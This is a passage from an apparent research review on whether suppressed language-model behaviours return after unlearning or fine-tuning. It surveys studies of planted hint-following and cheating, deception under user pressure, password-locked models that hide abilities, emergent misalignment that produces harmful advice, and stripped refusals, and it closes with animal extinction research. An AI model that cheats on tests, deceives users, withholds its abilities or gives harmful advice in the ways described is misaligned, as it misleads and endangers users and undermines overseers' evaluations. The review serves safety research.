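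The CLIP experiments suggest that gradient ascent does not always bring back earlier targets. When Lin and colleagues used it on the smaller of their two main CLIP models, accuracy on each earlier class ended no more than two percentage points above its level immediately after that class was unlearned. However, accuracy on the retained classes fell by about 15 points, so general damage to the model may have helped keep accuracy on the earlier classes low.

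Finally, the tests measure different things. Jang and colleagues looked for near-exact reproduction of long passages, which a small recovery might not produce. Their models could have regained the ability to paraphrase some of the content and still passed the test.

In the running example, cheating and virology are not competing labels, so the large returns seen in classifiers are a poor guide to how much cheating would come back.

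### The privacy onion effect

Removing some data can also expose other data that nobody asked to remove. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2022) named this the privacy onion effect. When they removed the training examples most vulnerable to a privacy attack and trained new models without them, other examples that had been safe became vulnerable to the same attack.

Nobody had suppressed the newly exposed examples, so the effect is not a case of reactivation. It also occurs when developers retrain from scratch, so a faulty unlearning method cannot be the explanation. If unlearning A makes a model reveal more about B, the result should therefore be compared with a model retrained without A, which might also reveal more about B. Only a rise beyond that would count against the unlearning method.

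Unlearning can also release a behaviour that somebody planted in a model, if the unlearned data had been masking it.

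## Suppressed behaviours after ordinary fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on mathematics might bring back suppressed cheating even if the developer never made the model unlearn virology. Several studies have tested how later fine-tuning affects suppressed behaviours in models that had not undergone unlearning. Unlike the work on benign relearning, these studies examine conduct, such as following hints or deceiving users, or whole abilities, such as writing correct code.

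### Two models trained to misbehave

He et al. built two misbehaving models. For the first, they took multiple-choice exam questions with worked solutions and put a hint pointing to a random wrong option in front of 80% of them. Some hints looked like grading code or metadata, and others presented the option as a professor's choice. Partway through each solution to a hinted question, they inserted a few sentences in which the solver notices the hint and decides to follow it, then changed the final answer to match. Fine-tuning on 2,000 questions produced a model that cheats by following such hints.

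They measured cheating on 200 other questions, each asked with and without a hint:

exploit rate = questions that the hint flips from the right answer to the hinted wrong one / questions answered correctly without the hint

The training raised this rate from 26.1% to 70.3% in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and from 19.8% to 71.9% in the smaller Qwen3-4B.

The second model was a version of GPT-OSS-20B fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code. It then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. When a user complained of boredom, for example, it suggested taking expired medicines. Another model graded 29.5% of its answers to eight open-ended questions as misaligned.

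To suppress the cheating, the researchers used 1,000 further questions with hints. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model on honest solutions. GRPO, a group-based reinforcement learning method, sampled four answers to each question and rewarded correct answers over hinted ones. Gradient ascent on the cheating examples worked badly. It left GPT-OSS-20B with an exploit rate of 44.7%. It cut Qwen3-4B's rate to 0.6%, but the model then answered only 0.7% of the hinted questions correctly, so it had mostly stopped giving sensible answers.

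The insecure-code model had no particular trigger to train against, so its suppression data consisted of safe, helpful answers to 500 general questions.

### How PEARL works

He and colleagues also proposed PEARL (Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), which addresses a gap in ordinary reinforcement learning. Once a model mostly answers honestly, nearly all its sampled answers are honest from the first word, so training rarely teaches it to recover from a bad start. If later fine-tuning makes bad starts more likely again, the model may carry on from them as it used to.

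PEARL therefore makes the model practise from bad starts:

1. Sample 50 answers to each question from the cheating model, and keep those that choose the hinted wrong option.
2. Optionally, fine-tune the model briefly on honest solutions.
3. Give the model three starting points for each question. One is blank, and the other two are the openings of a saved cheating answer, cut off at random after 1 to 256 tokens.
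4. Let the model write four continuations from each starting point.
5. Score each continuation +1 if it reaches the correct option and −1 if it reaches the hinted one, and discard any other answer.
6. Make the better continuations from each starting point more likely, without training the model on the saved openings themselves.

As in ordinary GRPO, only relative scores matter, here among continuations from the same starting point:

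advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose one of four continuations from a cheating start recovers and the other three don't. The mean score is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so the recovery gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all four scores are equal, there is no update, so most of the learning comes from the starting points where the model still fails.

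### Harmless data and the original bad data

The researchers then fine-tuned the suppressed models on 6,000 worked solutions unrelated to cheating, half in mathematics and half in programming. In separate runs, they retrained the suppressed models on the original cheating examples. The table gives exploit rates for GPT-OSS-20B, averaged over three runs.

| Suppression method | After suppression | After 6,000 harmless examples | After 500 cheating examples | After 2,000 cheating examples |
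|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 11.1% | 7.5% | 35.5% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 5.8% | 21.8% |

The harmless examples roughly doubled the exploit rate with every method, but the absolute change was small. After supervised fine-tuning, the model went from exploiting about seven questions to about twelve, out of roughly 110 that it could answer without a hint. All three rates stayed well below the untouched model's 26.1%, so the planted habit had only partly returned.

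PEARL's cheating rate rose by the fewest percentage points, but the odds of cheating about doubled with all three methods. PEARL may therefore do better after harmless training because its rate started lower, rather than because the training affects it less.

In Qwen3-4B, the changes were mostly small. The exploit rate rose from 3.9% to 4.5% after supervised fine-tuning and from 1.6% to 4.0% after PEARL. With GRPO, it fell from 74.8% to 5.2%. The GRPO model had collapsed during suppression and answered only a quarter of the ordinary questions correctly, so the harmless examples seem to have repaired it.

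The broader misalignment from insecure code barely increased after the harmless training. He and colleagues tested five suppressed versions of the insecure-code model, with 800 answers from each. No version gave more than about one extra misaligned answer, and the rate for the version suppressed by supervised fine-tuning fell from 3.6% to 0.9%. Part of the harmless data was ordinary programming, which may have counteracted the insecure code, though nobody tested this.

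Retraining on 2,000 cheating examples raised the cheating rate far more than retraining on the harmless data. In the models whose cheating had been suppressed by supervised fine-tuning or GRPO, 500 cheating examples raised it less than the 6,000 harmless ones, but they also involved much less training. Retraining on cheating can teach nearly any model to cheat, so these rates need comparing with those of a reference model.

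He and colleagues made this comparison for insecure code. After 18,000 training examples of it (three passes through the original set), the untouched model gave misaligned answers 26.5% of the time. The rate was 14.8% for the model suppressed by supervised fine-tuning and 1.7% for a version of PEARL with the optional first stage. The suppression training seems to have given these models some protection that outweighed whatever remained of the old behaviour, since an easily revived habit should have made them become misaligned faster than the untouched model.

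These retraining runs are also the best evidence that practising recovery helps. One comparison method used the same cheating openings as PEARL, but followed each with a fixed sentence of correction and an honest solution for the model to imitate. After retraining on 2,000 cheating examples, the model's exploit rate was 35.4%, no better than with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Seeing cheating openings was therefore not enough, and the model apparently had to try its own ways of recovering from them.

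PEARL also samples more answers per question than ordinary GRPO. To check whether this explained its success, the researchers gave both methods 24 answers per question on the insecure-code model. After 18,000 insecure examples, 1.5% of the GRPO model's answers were misaligned, compared with 0.12% for PEARL. However, supervised fine-tuning held up better than PEARL in Qwen3-4B after 2,000 cheating examples. Neither comparison shows that recovery practice protects a model during later fine-tuning on harmless data.

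### What happens to a model that nobody suppressed

He and colleagues do not report fine-tuning the untouched GPT-OSS-20B on the same 6,000 harmless examples, so the rise in the suppressed models might be a general effect of the data.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, included this comparison in a similar experiment. The models they used, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, already had a habit of following hints, so they did not plant one. They reduced the habit with consistency training, which teaches a model to respond to a question containing a hint as it would to the same question without the hint. Four versions of the method each match something different across the two prompts: the written answer, the internal activations, the pattern of attention to the question, or how often the model picks the hinted option.

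They then fine-tuned each suppressed model and the two original models for 125 steps on ordinary instructions and responses. The table shows how often a misleading hint made a model wrongly answer a question it would otherwise have got right.

| What the suppression matched | Gemma, before | Gemma, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 49.0% | 58.9% | 55.5% | 69.9% |
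| Written answers | 11.6% | 18.5% | 35.0% | 49.2% |
| Activations | 24.1% | 33.0% | 23.6% | 43.4% |
| Attention | 25.7% | 36.3% | 27.4% | 42.7% |
| Rate of hinted answers | 9.1% | 19.9% | 4.2% | 19.2% |

Hint-following rose in every suppressed model, but it rose about as much in the original models, by 10 percentage points in Gemma and 14 in Llama. Much of the apparent return was therefore probably a general effect of the fine-tuning. Llama even followed hints more often after training on its own answers to questions without hints, mixed with general instructions. The largest difference from an original was in the Llama model with matched activations, where hint-following rose by 20 points rather than 14, but the results varied too much between runs to rule out chance.

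The conclusion depends partly on whether the change is measured in percentage points or odds. Rises from 4.2% to 19.2% and from 55.5% to 69.9% are about the same in percentage points, but the odds of following a hint increased more than fivefold in the first case and less than doubled in the second. If fine-tuning adds to an underlying tendency, as in the example with two weights, odds are the better measure. By that measure, hint-following increased more in the most thoroughly suppressed Llama model than in the original. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the results.

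Some of the cheating model's rise from 5.9% to 11.1% could therefore have happened without any history of cheating. How much is unknown, because Gupta and colleagues used different models and data. Their original models are also an incomplete comparison, because they had not gone through the suppression training.

Gupta and colleagues also looked at what suppression had changed inside the models. Earlier work had identified a few attention heads (components that pass information between positions in the text) that carry information from a hint to the answer. The researchers replaced these heads' activity with their activity on the same question without the hint. In the suppressed models, this corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that hints still caused, compared with 82% in the original Gemma and 65% in the original Llama. Replacing random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%.

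When a suppressed model still follows a hint, it does so by largely the same route as before. At least two of the methods worked mainly by changing earlier layers so that less of the hint reached these heads. Later training could in principle let more of it through again, but the experiment did not check whether the harmless fine-tuning did this.

Suppression can also fail in new conditions without further training. The researchers had placed every hint before the question during training. When they moved the hint to the end of the prompt, the models with matched activations or attention followed it almost as often as the original models did. Anyone who fine-tunes a model and then tests it with hints in a different position could mistake this failure for a return of the suppressed behaviour.

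### Honest answers and deceptive answers

Harmless training had almost no effect in an experiment on deception. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna (2026) used QwQ-32B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, both of which write out their reasoning before they answer. In most of their tests, an instruction told the model to keep the user happy, and the user stated a false belief. The model counted as deceptive if it agreed with the user but gave the right answer when asked neutrally. Before any suppression, an automatic check found such agreement on 71.1% of the questions for QwQ and 63.1% for the DeepSeek model.

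Training each model to respond under pressure with the answer and reasoning it had given without pressure reduced the rates of the behaviour to 1.1% and 4.9%. After 100 more steps of fine-tuning on each model's own honest answers to related questions, the rates were still only 2.2% and 5.8%.

This harmless data was unusually favourable to the suppression, though, because training on honest answers could have strengthened the suppression of deception. Fine-tuning on mathematics problems would be a more neutral test.

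Fine-tuning for ten steps on deceptive answers to ten questions outside the suppression data raised the deception rates on other questions to 78.8% and 80.6%, above where they had started. Tang and Khanna also fine-tuned the original models on the same ten examples. Those models then gave deceptive answers to only 44% and 31% of the questions they had previously answered honestly. This suggests that the suppressed models were recovering a behaviour they had kept. The comparison is not exact, because the original models may have been especially hard to make deceptive on those questions.

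The suppression also made the models ignore harmless instructions as well as pressure. They kept only 2 of the 30 secrets they were asked to keep, compared with 27 or 28 originally. The researchers fixed this by adding examples of legitimate instructions, and a note in the training reasoning that acknowledges the pressure and declines to give in to it. The improved models kept almost all the secrets, but deception returned nearly as fast as in the earlier models.

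Preparing the models for retraining gave them limited protection. At each step of suppression, Tang and Khanna simulated a short attack with deceptive examples and trained the model to be honest after it. Ten deceptive examples then raised the rates only to 3.7% and 9.7%, but 25 were enough to defeat the protection in QwQ. The method resembles PEARL, but it trains the model to recover from bad weight updates rather than bad openings.

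### Data close to the hidden behaviour

Suppressed behaviours return fastest when the fine-tuning data exercises them in some form. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) proposed an explanation based on models trained on artificial tasks with fixed rules. Fine-tuning rarely changed these models' underlying abilities. It usually added a small transformation, which the paper calls a wrapper, that made an ability seem to have disappeared. When a model was trained further on a task where the ability was relevant, it began using the ability again within a few steps.

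They warned that fine-tuning on a task that only seems unrelated could accidentally remove a safety wrapper. But they found that this happens only if the hidden ability is relevant to the new task. Following hints doesn't help a model solve mathematics problems that contain none, so the wrapper account gives no strong reason to expect fine-tuning on such problems to bring back much cheating.

#### Password-locked models

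In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) deliberately hid abilities in models with 7 billion parameters by training them to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then fine-tuned these models on correct answers to prompts without the password, as an outside tester might. For tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single correct example was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance. Restoring it on multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples.

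The unlocking also spread between subjects. After training on 512 correct examples from one area of mathematics, the models recovered fully in the others. A model locked in both mathematics and programming regained its ability in one after training on the other. This happened even when each subject had its own password, although the spread was less consistent for multiple-choice questions. Perhaps the models had learned a general tendency to withhold correct answers, which training on any correct answers undid.

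The hidden behaviour, answering correctly, returned in one subject after training on another, but the training data still demonstrated correct answers. The equivalent for cheating would be to retrain a model to follow one kind of hint and find that it follows the other kinds again.

One minor result comes closer to showing that unhelpful data can bring back a suppressed behaviour. In two of the four tasks, fine-tuning on a few answers from the weak model slightly improved performance, although the locked models had learned to imitate exactly those answers. Greenblatt and colleagues treat this as a quirk of their method. In small models trained on an artificial task, the improvement appeared only when the locking was added by later fine-tuning, not when it was part of training from the start. Models locked from the start also needed two to four times as much data to unlock. Developers usually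 suppress behaviour late in training, so their models may be closer to the kind that is easier to unlock.

#### Recitation of books

Language models memorise parts of books during pretraining, and later training discourages them from reciting the text. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to reproduce the text of Haruki Murakami's novels from plot summaries. They then gave the models plot summaries of books by 32 other authors, collected 100 responses to each summary, and measured the share of each book's words that the responses reproduced in runs of at least five words.

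Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's responses covered 7.4% of the average test book, with no run longer than 26 words. After the Murakami training, the three models covered an average of 48.5% of the books by other authors. Most of this coverage came from runs of five to nine words, so the average exaggerates how much text the models could recite. But some runs exceeded 460 words, and GPT-4o reproduced 69% of *Coraline* in runs of more than 50 words. A model could not have learned such passages from Murakami's novels, so a reference model is hardly needed to show that they were already in the weights.

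Liu and colleagues could measure both the suppression and the return in Llama 3.1 405B because its developer released versions from before and after instruction tuning. Coverage reached 92% in the earlier version. Instruction tuning reduced it to between 10.5% and 24.5%, depending on the book, and fine-tuning on Murakami then raised it to between 49.7% and 80.3%.

The amount restored depended heavily on the fine-tuning text. In a test on *The Handmaid's Tale*, training on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well as training on Murakami. Training on machine-written stories in the same format restored very little. The researchers attribute this to pretraining, which almost certainly included Woolf's novels but not the machine-written stories. Reciting from memory would help a model reproduce a novel it has already seen, but not a story that is new to it. The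 hidden ability was therefore relevant only to the Woolf task, as the wrapper account requires.

Woolf's novels are legally harmless data, and a company that builds a writing assistant might well use them. But as a test of whether a suppressed behaviour returns, fine-tuning on them is close to training the behaviour itself, because it gives the model practice at reciting books.

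## Links between behaviours that training can expose

Fine-tuning can also bring out a behaviour that its data never exercises, if the model has learned to associate that behaviour with one that the data does contain. For example, if a model associated some feature of the customer's mathematics data with cheating, training on that data could bring out the cheating even if the data contained no hints.

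### Links learned from documents

Hahm and colleagues deliberately coupled behaviours by inventing three characters, each with two unrelated traits. Acaciawl loves owls and acacia trees. Quanquer is fascinated by quantum mechanics and wants to conquer humanity. Ducky explains science in the manner of a rubber duck and urges people to give up their human friends.

For each character, the researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-OSS-20B to predict the text of 1,000 documents about it, such as encyclopaedia entries, news articles and extracts from novels, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary web text. They then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only one of the habits, such as the duck-like explanations. They tested for the other habit by asking the models ten questions that might bring it out, ten times each.

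A model that had read about the character Ducky and then practised duck-like science explanations began telling users to let their friendships go, although the science data did not mention friends. Untrained habits like this one appeared in 23% to 93% of answers, depending on the character and the model, compared with 0% after the reading or the practice alone.

To test whether any further fine-tuning would have had this effect, Hahm and colleagues trained Qwen on similar habits that the documents had not linked to anything, such as a love of cats or eagles, an interest in chemistry, or explanations in the style of a schoolteacher. The untrained habit then appeared in only 0% to 10% of answers, compared with 49% to 93% after training on the linked habit.

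The documents may explain some of this selectivity. The instructions for writing about Acaciawl included a rule that anyone who prefers another animal also prefers another tree, so training on eagles could have made the model less likely to choose acacias. But the instructions for Ducky had no such rule, and the rates for that character were still only 0% and 4%.

Links can also combine. In another experiment, the researchers added documents about a new character who discourages friendships and recommends whisky as a birthday present for classmates. After fine-tuning on duck-like explanations alone, the model recommended whisky in 64% of answers. The equivalent rates were 71% for Quanquer and 100% for Acaciawl. No document described both duck-like explanations and whisky, so a developer could not find the link by searching for a text that mentions both.

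A link between two behaviours does not always work in both directions. Fine-tuning on a love of acacia trees brought out the love of owls in 100% of answers, and fine-tuning on world conquest brought out the interest in quantum mechanics in 97%. But fine-tuning on discouraging friendships never brought out the duck-like style, perhaps because the training answers were written in an ordinary voice.

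#### Links without further training

The links also affected the models' answers without any fine-tuning on the habits. When a system prompt instructed models trained on the documents to adopt one habit, the other appeared in 45% to 56% of answers on average. The same prompts had no such effect on a model that had not been trained on the documents.

Adding a direction that represents one habit to the model's activations made the model show the other habit in 60% to 90% of answers at the best settings. The researchers tried many settings, with only ten answers for each. The effect remained after they removed the part of the direction that overlapped with the other habit's direction, so simple overlap does not explain it.

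Hahm and colleagues had expected such links because a model may treat one habit as a sign of which character it is playing, and then show that character's other habits. In terms of the first-order rule, the documents may have aligned the two habits' gradients more closely, but the researchers did not measure this.

#### Unlearning a linked habit

Unlearning stopped the linked habit from appearing. Before fine-tuning a model on one habit, Hahm and colleagues applied 50 steps of NPO to 1,000 questions and answers that showed the linked one. Fine-tuning still taught the intended habit, which appeared in 98% to 100% of answers, but the unlearned habit stayed at 0% for all three characters.

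This counts against reactivation in this setting, because the fine-tuning that had been best at bringing out the habit no longer did so. But the researchers knew which habit to unlearn and tested it with questions much like those in the forget set. They did not check whether unlearning one habit brought out a different one, which the full claim requires.

These habits were also latent. The models had read about them but never shown them, so there was no suppressed behaviour to reactivate. A closer test would be to teach a model to discourage friendships, suppress that habit, and then fine-tune the model on duck-like explanations. The habit might be harder to suppress if the model had practised it rather than only read about it, or the suppression might break the link, as NPO seems to have done.

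### Unlearning refusals

Unlearning one behaviour can change related ones immediately. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, used NPO to make safety-trained models stop refusing requests in one domain. Their forget set consisted of a model's own refusals, with no harmful answers. They ran the experiment once on cybersecurity refusals and once on refusals in a broader domain they called safety. The table shows the percentage of requests each model refused.

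| Type of request | Mistral 7B, original | Cybersecurity refusals unlearned | Safety refusals unlearned | Qwen2.5 7B, original | Cybersecurity refusals unlearned | Safety refusals unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 93.0 | 10.0 | 13.0 |
| Safety | 94.0 | 64.0 | 36.6 | 98.0 | 91.0 | 18.3 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 94.5 | 39.5 | 100.0 | 94.5 | 62.0 |
| Toxicity | 100.0 | 99.0 | 96.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 71.0 |
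| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 39.6 | 16.7 | 41.7 | 41.7 | 33.3 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 28.0 | 9.5 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 25.0 |

Unlearning cybersecurity refusals had little effect elsewhere, except that Mistral's refusal rate for safety requests fell by 30 percentage points. Unlearning safety refusals had much wider effects. Afterwards, both models refused cybersecurity requests even less often than the targeted safety requests.

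General damage to the models is unlikely to explain the spread, since both kept nearly all of their accuracy on a general knowledge test. The spread also occurs without unlearning. When Mushtaq and colleagues instead fine-tuned the models on answers that complied with the requests, refusals in other domains fell in a similar pattern.

In this experiment, A is refusing one kind of request and B is complying with another kind. Safety training had suppressed B, but it returned as soon as the models unlearned A, without later training on a task C. A and B are responses to different prompts, so the probability freed by unlearning A cannot directly explain the return of B. More likely, the models use some of the same internal mechanisms to refuse requests in different domains.

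#### Overlapping concepts

Mushtaq and colleagues looked for signs of this overlap before any unlearning. For each domain, they recorded the original Mistral's activations in an early layer at the end of 200 prompts. They then found the main direction in which these activations varied, which they call the domain's concept vector. They then measured how closely the cybersecurity and safety vectors matched the activations for prompts from other domains.

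The cybersecurity vector was most similar to safety prompts, while the safety vector overlapped with every other domain. These similarities match the pattern of lost refusals, but this is a correlation based on only two unlearned domains. The safety prompts also came from several general collections of harmful requests, so their breadth might explain both the overlap and the spread of lost refusals.

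#### Keeping the other refusals

To limit the spread, the researchers added ordinary training on a retain set made up of refusals from the other domains and harmless instructions. Mistral's refusal rate for cybersecurity requests then recovered to 69.5%, slightly above the original rate, while the model still refused only 40.9% of safety requests. Its refusal rate for bias requests rose only from 39.5% to 56.5%, compared with 96.5% originally. Qwen's refusal rate for cybersecurity requests rose from 13% to 55%, compared with 93% originally.

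The repair depends on knowing which other behaviours to protect, just as NPO's success on linked habits depended on knowing which habit to unlearn. A developer who never considered that the model might cheat would not put examples of honest answers in the retain set.

#### When the unlearned material is not a refusal

Unlearning information can also weaken refusals. *Revocable Learned State via Process Sidecars* (2026) describes small models that had learned a secret and received safety training. Gradient ascent on the secret made it harder to extract but destroyed the models' trained refusals, even though the default objective included a term for safety. NPO damaged the refusals less, and RMU did almost no damage to them but left the secret easy to detect.

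This is closer to the running example, because A is information and has no obvious connection to refusing. But a model that stops refusing may still not comply. Gradient ascent often degrades the text a model produces, so the loss of refusals alone does not show that a suppressed behaviour has returned.

Some plausible links between behaviours are weak when tested. In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) tested whether a less sycophantic model would refuse more harmful requests. They fine-tuned models on flattering answers while adding a direction associated with sycophancy to their activations. The direction produced some of the flattery during training, so fine-tuning had to change the weights less to produce the rest. After the researchers removed the direction, their largest model was 62% less sycophantic than one with ordinary fine-tuning, but it refused direct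 harmful requests only 2.1% more often. Random directions sometimes increased refusals as much.

A stronger link appeared when the harmful requests included a sentence pressing the model to comply. Ordinary fine-tuning on flattery made the models much less likely to refuse under this pressure, and in a selected version of the largest model, the added direction prevented about 95% of the drop in refusals. A test without pressure would have missed most of this effect. Similarly, a link between unlearning virology and cheating might appear only when a question contains a hint.

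### Emergent misalignment

The insecure-code model that He and colleagues built showed emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow examples of bad behaviour leads to broad misbehaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) summarises the original experiment by Betley and colleagues, in which a model trained on insecure code praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice.

When Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared, so the apparent intention behind the code must have mattered. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) compares two explanations.

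On the persona account, a model already has a general representation of what kind of author is writing, and uses it on every topic. Bad code is evidence of a careless or malicious author, so fine-tuning on it shifts that representation and changes unrelated answers too. On the by-product account, the model need not already have a representation of a bad character, because training changes whichever weights help with the narrow task, and some of these also happen to control other behaviours.

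#### Evidence for a persona

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning on incorrect advice. They used a sparse autoencoder, trained on ordinary pretraining text, to break the activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. One of the features that fine-tuning strengthened most corresponded to a toxic character. Strengthening this feature in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them.

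Nadaf looked for such a persona in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning. The model processed identical answers after two prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other describing the same speaker as careful, so the difference in activations reflected how the speaker was described. The main directions of this difference were similar for four unrelated subjects, including medicine and code.

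Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, raised the rate of misaligned answers from zero to as much as 45.4%.

This is strong evidence that the directions matter, but the removal also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was being trained to give. So it might have prevented the model from playing any bad character, rather than only stopping the behaviour from spreading. The evidence comes from one model that had already been instruction-tuned, so it does not show whether the persona came from pretraining.

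Nadaf's attempts to edit the weights after harmful fine-tuning resemble cases where a behaviour is suppressed but not removed. In one test, Nadaf edited some of the weights to clear the persona from them. Adding the persona directions to the edited model's activations produced misalignment at the same strength as before the edit, and about 97% of the persona representation had re-formed in the space the edit had supposedly cleared.

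In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) found that the persona's role depends on the training method. After a Qwen2.5-32B model was trained on insecure code, 3.4% of its answers were misaligned when the training used low-rank LoRA, compared with 0.3% when all the weights could change. In another experiment, steering a model away from the persona while training it on bad medical advice raised its misalignment rate from about 24% to 50%. Drake and Eberstadt attribute this increase to training compensating for the steering. Removing a direction had the opposite effect, but Nadaf points out that this is a different operation.

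#### Evidence that the training data matters

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far each test prompt was from the harmful training prompts in the original model's activations. After fine-tuning, the model gave more harmful answers to prompts closer to the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Models told to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind, which suggests that training on bad examples does not simply switch the model to an evil character.

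The correlation overstates how easy prediction is, because Li and colleagues averaged harmfulness over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the result from the best layer. But other tests also suggest that the data matters. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content reduced misalignment by about half on average.

The direction associated with misalignment also varied with the training data. In one model, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, while those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 15.3%. So a single persona direction shared by all such models cannot be the whole explanation.

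How far bad behaviour spreads also depends on which layers learn it. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on bad advice in one domain and tested them in others. They found an approximate relationship

Φ⁻¹(rate in the other domain) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the training domain)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the same line, so it reduced the spread mainly by making the model learn less of the trained behaviour.

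For advice that spread from medicine to do-it-yourself repairs, the slope β depended on which layers could learn. It was 0.63 when only the first three layers could learn and 0.37 when only the last three could. If the rate in the training domain rose from 50% to 84%, a starting rate of 16% in the other domain would rise to about 36% with the steeper slope and 26% with the shallower one. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made little difference.

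Nadaf's results are also compatible with the by-product account. Fine-tuning on harmless data from four domains raised the log-probability of a set of misaligned answers by 115 units, compared with 128 units for bad data. But only 1.0% of the model's own answers were misaligned after the harmless training, compared with 26.9% after training on bad data. Both kinds of training also made aligned answers more likely. Most of the change in log-probability was therefore a general effect of fine-tuning, and a smaller part was specific to bad data.

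#### Is it a return of old behaviour?

Emergent misalignment would be a case of reactivation if narrow fine-tuning mainly wore away safety training and exposed earlier behaviour. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared the harmlessness scores of fine-tuned models with those of the pretrained models they came from, question by question. On the larger question sets, the scores had an average correlation of about 0.30, which suggests some shared tendencies but accounts for only about 9% of the variation between questions.

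Experiments by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI are evidence against weakened safety training as the main cause of emergent misalignment. They repeated the fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. This version was not broadly misaligned beforehand, but training on incorrect advice made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Drake and Eberstadt also distinguished a general drift towards the unaligned base model from movement towards the persona. The drift was large but not specific to the training that caused emergent misalignment.

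Both processes may occur together. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found that harmful fine-tuning in four models strengthened features linked to deception and manipulation and weakened features linked to safety and the assistant's identity.

### What the two accounts predict for A and B

Facts about viruses reveal little about an author's character, so the persona account gives no general reason to expect cheating to return when a model unlearns those facts. The risk may depend on the unlearning method, though. Some developers train the model to give wrong answers, which resemble the incorrect health advice that caused emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. This might strengthen a dishonest persona and bring back the cheating. Training the model to say "I don't know" should carry less risk.

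On this account, training on correct mathematics solutions would probably weaken the cheating again, since a few hundred harmless examples can realign a misaligned model. The cheating would then be worst right after the model unlearned A and fade during training on C, the opposite of what the full claim requires. It might still appear in some contexts, because *Conditional misalignment* found that models realigned this way could pass ordinary tests but misbehave when a prompt contained certain cues.

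Under the by-product account, any unlearning method could bring B back or suppress it further, depending on how the weight changes affect B. Training on C could add to the effect or reverse it, even if all the mathematics were correct. If the effects of unlearning spread as those of harmful fine-tuning did in Li and colleagues' experiments, cheating should return most on questions whose activations resemble those of the forget set, such as multiple-choice questions about biology.

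If the cheating returns because fine-tuning strengthened a dishonest persona, other kinds of deception should increase too, but if it returns as a by-product of shared weights, it could return alone.

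## What animal studies found about the return of extinguished behaviour

Psychologists have studied the return of suppressed behaviour in animals for about a century. Extinction is the decline of a learned response when the expected outcome no longer follows. A rat that has heard a tone just before a foot shock soon freezes whenever it hears the tone. If the experimenter then plays the tone many times without the shock, the freezing fades. Lever pressing fades in the same way once it stops producing food.

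Early models of conditioning, such as the Rescorla-Wagner rule, treated extinction as unlearning, so they predicted that a response would be no stronger in a later test than at the end of extinction. Experiments have repeatedly contradicted this prediction. *Connecting extinction learning in the laboratory and the wild* (Anselme and Güntürkün, 2026) describes extinction in mammals, birds, fish, amphibians, insects and molluscs, and several kinds of change that bring the response back.

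### Time, surroundings and reminders

Spontaneous recovery is the return of an extinguished response after time has passed. Ivan Pavlov trained dogs to salivate at the sound of a metronome by following it with meat powder. After he extinguished the response, a break of minutes to hours was enough to bring it back. Haubrich, Machado and colleagues (2017), in *Enhancement of extinction memory by pharmacological and behavioral interventions*, trained rats to fear a chamber by giving them shocks there, then left them in it for 30 minutes without shocks. The rats froze little the next day. Groups tested again 7 or 14 days later still froze little, but fear had returned in those tested after 21 or 28 days.

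People show the same effect. *Additivity of resurgence and spontaneous recovery* (Bernal-Gamboa, Gámez and Podlesnik, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which students clicked a mouse to shoot enemy vehicles in a computer game. The students clicked more than 100 times a minute while clicking worked and fewer than 20 times a minute after extinction. When they came back 48 hours later, they clicked more than 40 times a minute.

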